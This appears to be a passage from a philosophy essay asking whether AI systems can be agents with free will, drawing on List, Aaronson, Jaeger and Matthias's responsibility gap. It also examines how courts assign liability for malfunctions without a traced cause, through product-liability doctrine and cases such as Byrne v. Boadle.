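If the man in the café orders coffee *because* he wants to stay awake, that desire is connected with his order. Weakening the connection, so that the same desire might just as easily have led him to order soup, would give him less control over what he orders. An open future therefore can't supply the control that separates an agent from a roulette wheel, although some freedom may require one, as Kane and van Inwagen believe. We still need an account of agency that explains where this control comes from.

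### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions for free will. A thing must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternative courses of action, and those states must make the difference to what it does. He illustrates the last condition with a committee member who raises his arm to vote "yes". The member's intention controls the movement if he would not have raised his arm without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in other similar circumstances. List believes this account is compatible with a deterministic brain.

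The condition about alternatives is the difficult one, because a deterministic system has only one possible next state. List answers that what is possible depends on how much detail we include when we describe the system. Suppose a man's brain can be in either of two exact states, and in both he wants a hot drink but hasn't decided which. One state always leads to tea and the other to coffee. A neuroscientist who knew the exact state would find only one possible outcome. But "he wants a hot drink and hasn't decided" is compatible with both outcomes, and List thinks this less detailed description is the one that matters when we explain what people do.

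Alternatives of this kind are common. A spinning coin has two possible outcomes if we say only that it is in the air, but one if we specify its exact motion. List must therefore rely mainly on his condition about beliefs and goals to exclude coins. A sceptic will add that the man has alternatives only because the description leaves out details, and that he would order the same drink every time in a replay from the same exact state. List would accept the point about the replay but deny that it matters, because "he could have ordered tea" is not a claim about the man's neurons.

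List also denies that freedom requires unpredictability. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know he prefers one, but he still faces a choice whenever he enters a restaurant.

For List, whether a computer could meet the conditions depends on whether treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. He excludes thermostats. He also excludes chess computers, because we could describe one, without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position to a single next position. This second exclusion is less secure, because more or less anyone would state the rule by referring to what the program is trying to maximise. List concedes in a footnote that if we can state the rule only in that way, we haven't really got rid of the choice.

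For more complex systems, List leaves the question open, though he thinks free will in AI is much less far-fetched than people expect. Martela (2025) goes further in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, concluding that systems that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to carry out plans have "functional free will". One of his examples is Voyager, a program that explores the game Minecraft and sets itself tasks. List dislikes the word "functional" because it suggests an inferior version of free will.

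Martela doesn't think this frees the systems from their makers' influence. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that developers who instruct an AI to behave in a certain way pass their own moral convictions to it. Samuel could have made the same claim, but he would have drawn the opposite conclusion from it.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers of science in Tehran, objects that List's framework is ambiguous about functional autonomy. An older worry about judging agency by the success of an explanation is that success depends partly on who is explaining. If researchers learned to explain a language model entirely through its circuits, it would be odd to say that the model had therefore lost its free will. List tries to avoid this problem by treating a good explanation as evidence of agency,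 not as what agency consists in.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture is capable of it. Engineers have adopted the word "agent" independently of the philosophical debate. The paper cites a survey in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI said they were exploring or building "AI agents".

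### Whether anyone could copy a person

Aaronson, a computer scientist, asks whether anyone could predict what a person will do, using physically possible means that don't destroy the person. He sets aside what makes a choice "willed", which he considers outside science. He calls a system "free" if it has *Knightian* unpredictability, named after a term in economics, which means that nobody can reliably state even the probabilities of what it will do. He calls all other systems "mechanistic". A radioactive atom is mechanistic in this sense, because physicists know exactly how likely it is to decay in the next hour. He tends to think that free will requires this kind of freedom but is not the same thing.

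According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum details in the brain affect what a person does, nobody could scan the person completely, make a duplicate and watch what the duplicate does first. If such details don't matter, a good enough scan might be possible, and people would be as predictable as a digital computer with a random-number generator. Aaronson considers whether they matter an unsolved scientific question. He also speculates that some of the relevant details go back to the early universe and that no one could ever assign probabilities to them, but says he remains sceptical of this idea.

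Aaronson's proposal gives Premise 4 its best chance of being true, because it identifies a difference between people and computers that experiments might confirm. Copying and resetting a customer in a café might be difficult because of a law of physics rather than a lack of equipment.

But this may not be a difference in *agency*. Aaronson considers a computer that takes its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the strong sense, then so is the computer. He argues that the gerbil is easy to separate from the program, which would work just as well with ordinary random numbers, whereas nobody knows how to divide a brain similarly. That is a good reason not to call the program free. It also suggests that unpredictability matters less than how it relates to everything else the thing does. If someone did copy the man in the café, and the copy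 also ordered coffee to stay awake before a meeting, most people would probably conclude that there were now two agents.

### Staying alive

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the fact that a living cell makes its own parts. Its enzymes help produce the proteins and fats from which it builds its membrane, and the membrane maintains the steady chemical conditions that the enzymes need to work. If the cell stops making its parts, it dies. Jaeger argues that every organism therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on existing, and that its other goals grow out of this one, so that even a bacterium swims towards food on its own behalf.

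A program, by contrast, does nothing to stay in existence. Someone can save a copy, erase the program and load it again a year later, and it will work as well as before. Its goals come from the people who wrote it, chose its training data or set it a task. Jaeger concludes that "AI agent" is a misnomer and that making models larger won't change this, because agency depends on how a thing is organised. He doesn't entirely rule out artificial agents, but he expects any future ones to come from a biological laboratory.

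Jaeger has found a real difference between cells and current software, and his argument, unlike the everyday one, doesn't depend on anything breaking. Its weak point is the step from self-maintenance to having goals of one's own. Natural selection produced the bacterium's tendency to stay alive, and the bacterium can't question it or give it up. A patient in a coma also keeps making cells. The behaviour that most interests people who discuss agency, such as a lawyer dropping a client or a man changing his usual order, has little to do with building membranes. Jaeger could reply, correctly, that this behaviour grew out of self-maintenance, but that doesn't show it couldn't arise another way.

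He also argues that organisms are unpredictable even in principle, because they keep building new constraints on their own behaviour. A program can surprise people because they can't work through all its steps in advance, but its rules stay fixed. His claim about organisms goes further than the biology he describes, since a cell could make all its own parts and still follow deterministic laws.

These accounts draw the line in different places:

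| | List: free will | Aaronson: freedom | Jaeger: natural agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | No | No | No |
| Chess computer | No | No | No |
| AI agent built on a language model | Possibly | No | No |
| Bacterium | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Adult human | Yes | Open question | Yes |

Of the three tests, only Aaronson's concerns predictability, and none depends on whether anyone can trace a thing's errors. On Jaeger's account, a bacterium that swims towards poison because of a mutated receptor would still be an agent, even though a biologist could trace the fault exactly.

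### Who takes the blame for a fault

People may care about the difference between agents and machines mainly because they want to know whom to blame. Tracing a fault does seem to affect blame differently for agents than for machines.

In 1987 Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres across the Toronto area to his in-laws' home, where he killed his mother-in-law and seriously injured his father-in-law. Experts testified that he had been sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. Sleepwalking excused Parks, and nobody else took the blame. When a machine is at fault, someone else usually does take the blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the example of a candle. The owner is responsible if he burns down his house while using the candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

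People are agents and candles are not, but tracing a failure to its cause doesn't establish that difference. Blame moves from a candle to its maker because the maker could have tested it. Blame can also move from a person to a manufacturer. In 2012 a French appeal court ordered the drug company GlaxoSmithKline to pay damages to Didier Jambart, who had become a compulsive gambler while taking its medicine for Parkinson's disease. And a person isn't always excused because their action had a cause. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of Emil Decina, who had a seizure at the wheel and killed four children, because he knew he was prone to seizures and had driven anyway.

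Responsibility in all these cases depends on who could have prevented the harm. Matthias bases his argument on this. He holds that blame requires control, and that someone has control only if they know the relevant facts and can choose among suitable actions. A manufacturer gives the operator control by describing in the manual how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves otherwise, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer.

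A machine that learns after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. The operators didn't choose these behaviours and the manufacturers couldn't have predicted them. Learning by trial and error also requires errors, so designers can't promise to remove them. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible, and calls this the *responsibility gap*.

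He contrasts these machines with older programs, whose errors "can always be identified, isolated and fixed". That is premise 2, and it isn't true of older programs either. AECL's engineers couldn't at first reproduce the Therac-25's fault, which nobody had predicted. Yet few people would say AECL therefore bore no responsibility. The company had left out the interlocks that would have made the fault harmless, and that decision was fully under its control. So either the gap is much older than learning machines, or responsibility never depended on predicting and tracing each error.

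Most replies to Matthias take the second view in some form. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, thinks we should see a robot's actions as collaborations that people start, supervise and manage. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about military robots in 2016, compared them with other products that will sometimes fail however well people build them. Society can decide what rate of failure it will tolerate. If a robot fails more often than that, someone has designed or approved it badly, but a particular accident involving a robot within the limit may be nobody's fault.

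Matthias had anticipated this last suggestion. He wrote that knowing 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly does not rule out errors, so it does not establish who is responsible for one. He is right about the particular error, but whoever decided to install a lift that would probably strand a few people each year can answer for that decision. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

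The remaining gap is one of blame, and it isn't unique to machines. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, even though no learning is involved.

### Liability without a traced cause

Courts have to decide cases even when philosophers still disagree and engineers haven't found the fault, so they have ways of assigning liability without knowing what went wrong.

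In the United States, a rule called the *malfunction doctrine* lets a jury infer that a defect in a product caused harm, without proof of any specific defect. Section 3 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, sets out a common version with two conditions. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and other causes must not have been solely responsible for it. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a woman had died in a house fire that began in the kitchen. Her family blamed the refrigerator's wiring, while the defendants blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family had offered evidence against the stove as a cause and didn't have to prove exactly what was wrong with the refrigerator.

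Courts can apply similar reasoning to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a claim over the sudden acceleration of a 2005 Toyota Camry go forward, although the driver's experts couldn't identify the precise software error. Toyota said the driver must have pressed the wrong pedal. There was no trace of either a pedal error or a software bug, but the judge thought a jury could decide which had caused the acceleration.

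The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, contains a rule of this kind and covers software as well as physical goods. Under Article 10(2)(c), a court must presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. Under Article 10(4), if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Under Article 7, courts must also take account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, the feature that worried Matthias. The new rules will apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive will still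 cover older ones.

Sometimes the law doesn't even require a defect. JetBlue 1230 was an international flight, so under the Montreal Convention its injured passengers can claim compensation from the airline, up to a fixed limit, without proving that anyone was at fault. Those claims don't depend on whether investigators trace the incident to a cosmic ray.

Courts can also disbelieve a machine's records. *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (Wein, 1992) describes the case of Dorothy Judd, who sued Citibank for $800. The bank's computer showed that she had made two withdrawals from a cash machine in the early afternoon, but her employer confirmed in a letter that she had been at work. The judge awarded her the money. In Wein's account, nobody identified a fault in the cash machine.

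These rules assume that a malfunction must have come from somewhere in the product, and judges reason about people in the same way. Someone might otherwise take the rules as support for premise 1. In the English case of *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that barrels don't fall out of windows without negligence, and left it to the owner to prove otherwise. Nobody traced the slip or suggested that it might have had no cause. Wein notes that employers also have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even if the employers took no part in it.

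### Agency and the capacity to suffer

List distinguishes agency from the capacity to suffer, though the two are often confused. He thinks companies may meet his three conditions for free will, since they pursue goals, choose among options and act on their choices, but hardly anyone believes that a company can feel pain. A newborn baby, by contrast, can feel pain long before it can weigh up courses of action, and nobody would blame it for anything.

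Some philosophers hold that agency requires consciousness, which would connect the two more closely than List allows. Even then, whether investigators can trace a thing's faults would have no evident bearing on whether it suffers. People with inherited erythromelalgia have attacks of burning pain in their feet and hands. Geneticists have traced the condition to mutations in a gene called SCN9A, which make the neurons that signal pain fire too easily. Other mutations disable the same gene, and people who have them feel no pain at all. Doctors therefore know very precisely what causes the burning pain, but patients suffer no less because of that. Conversely, no one has discovered what set off the data spikes on Qantas 72, but that is no reason to think the unit was in distress.

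Jaeger thinks an algorithm can't want or need anything because it isn't alive. If he is right, that would be a much better reason to doubt that a computer suffers than a log of its errors. It would also be a reason to reconsider whether a machine could suffer if it had to keep itself in existence, even if its engineers could easily find out why it had broken down.
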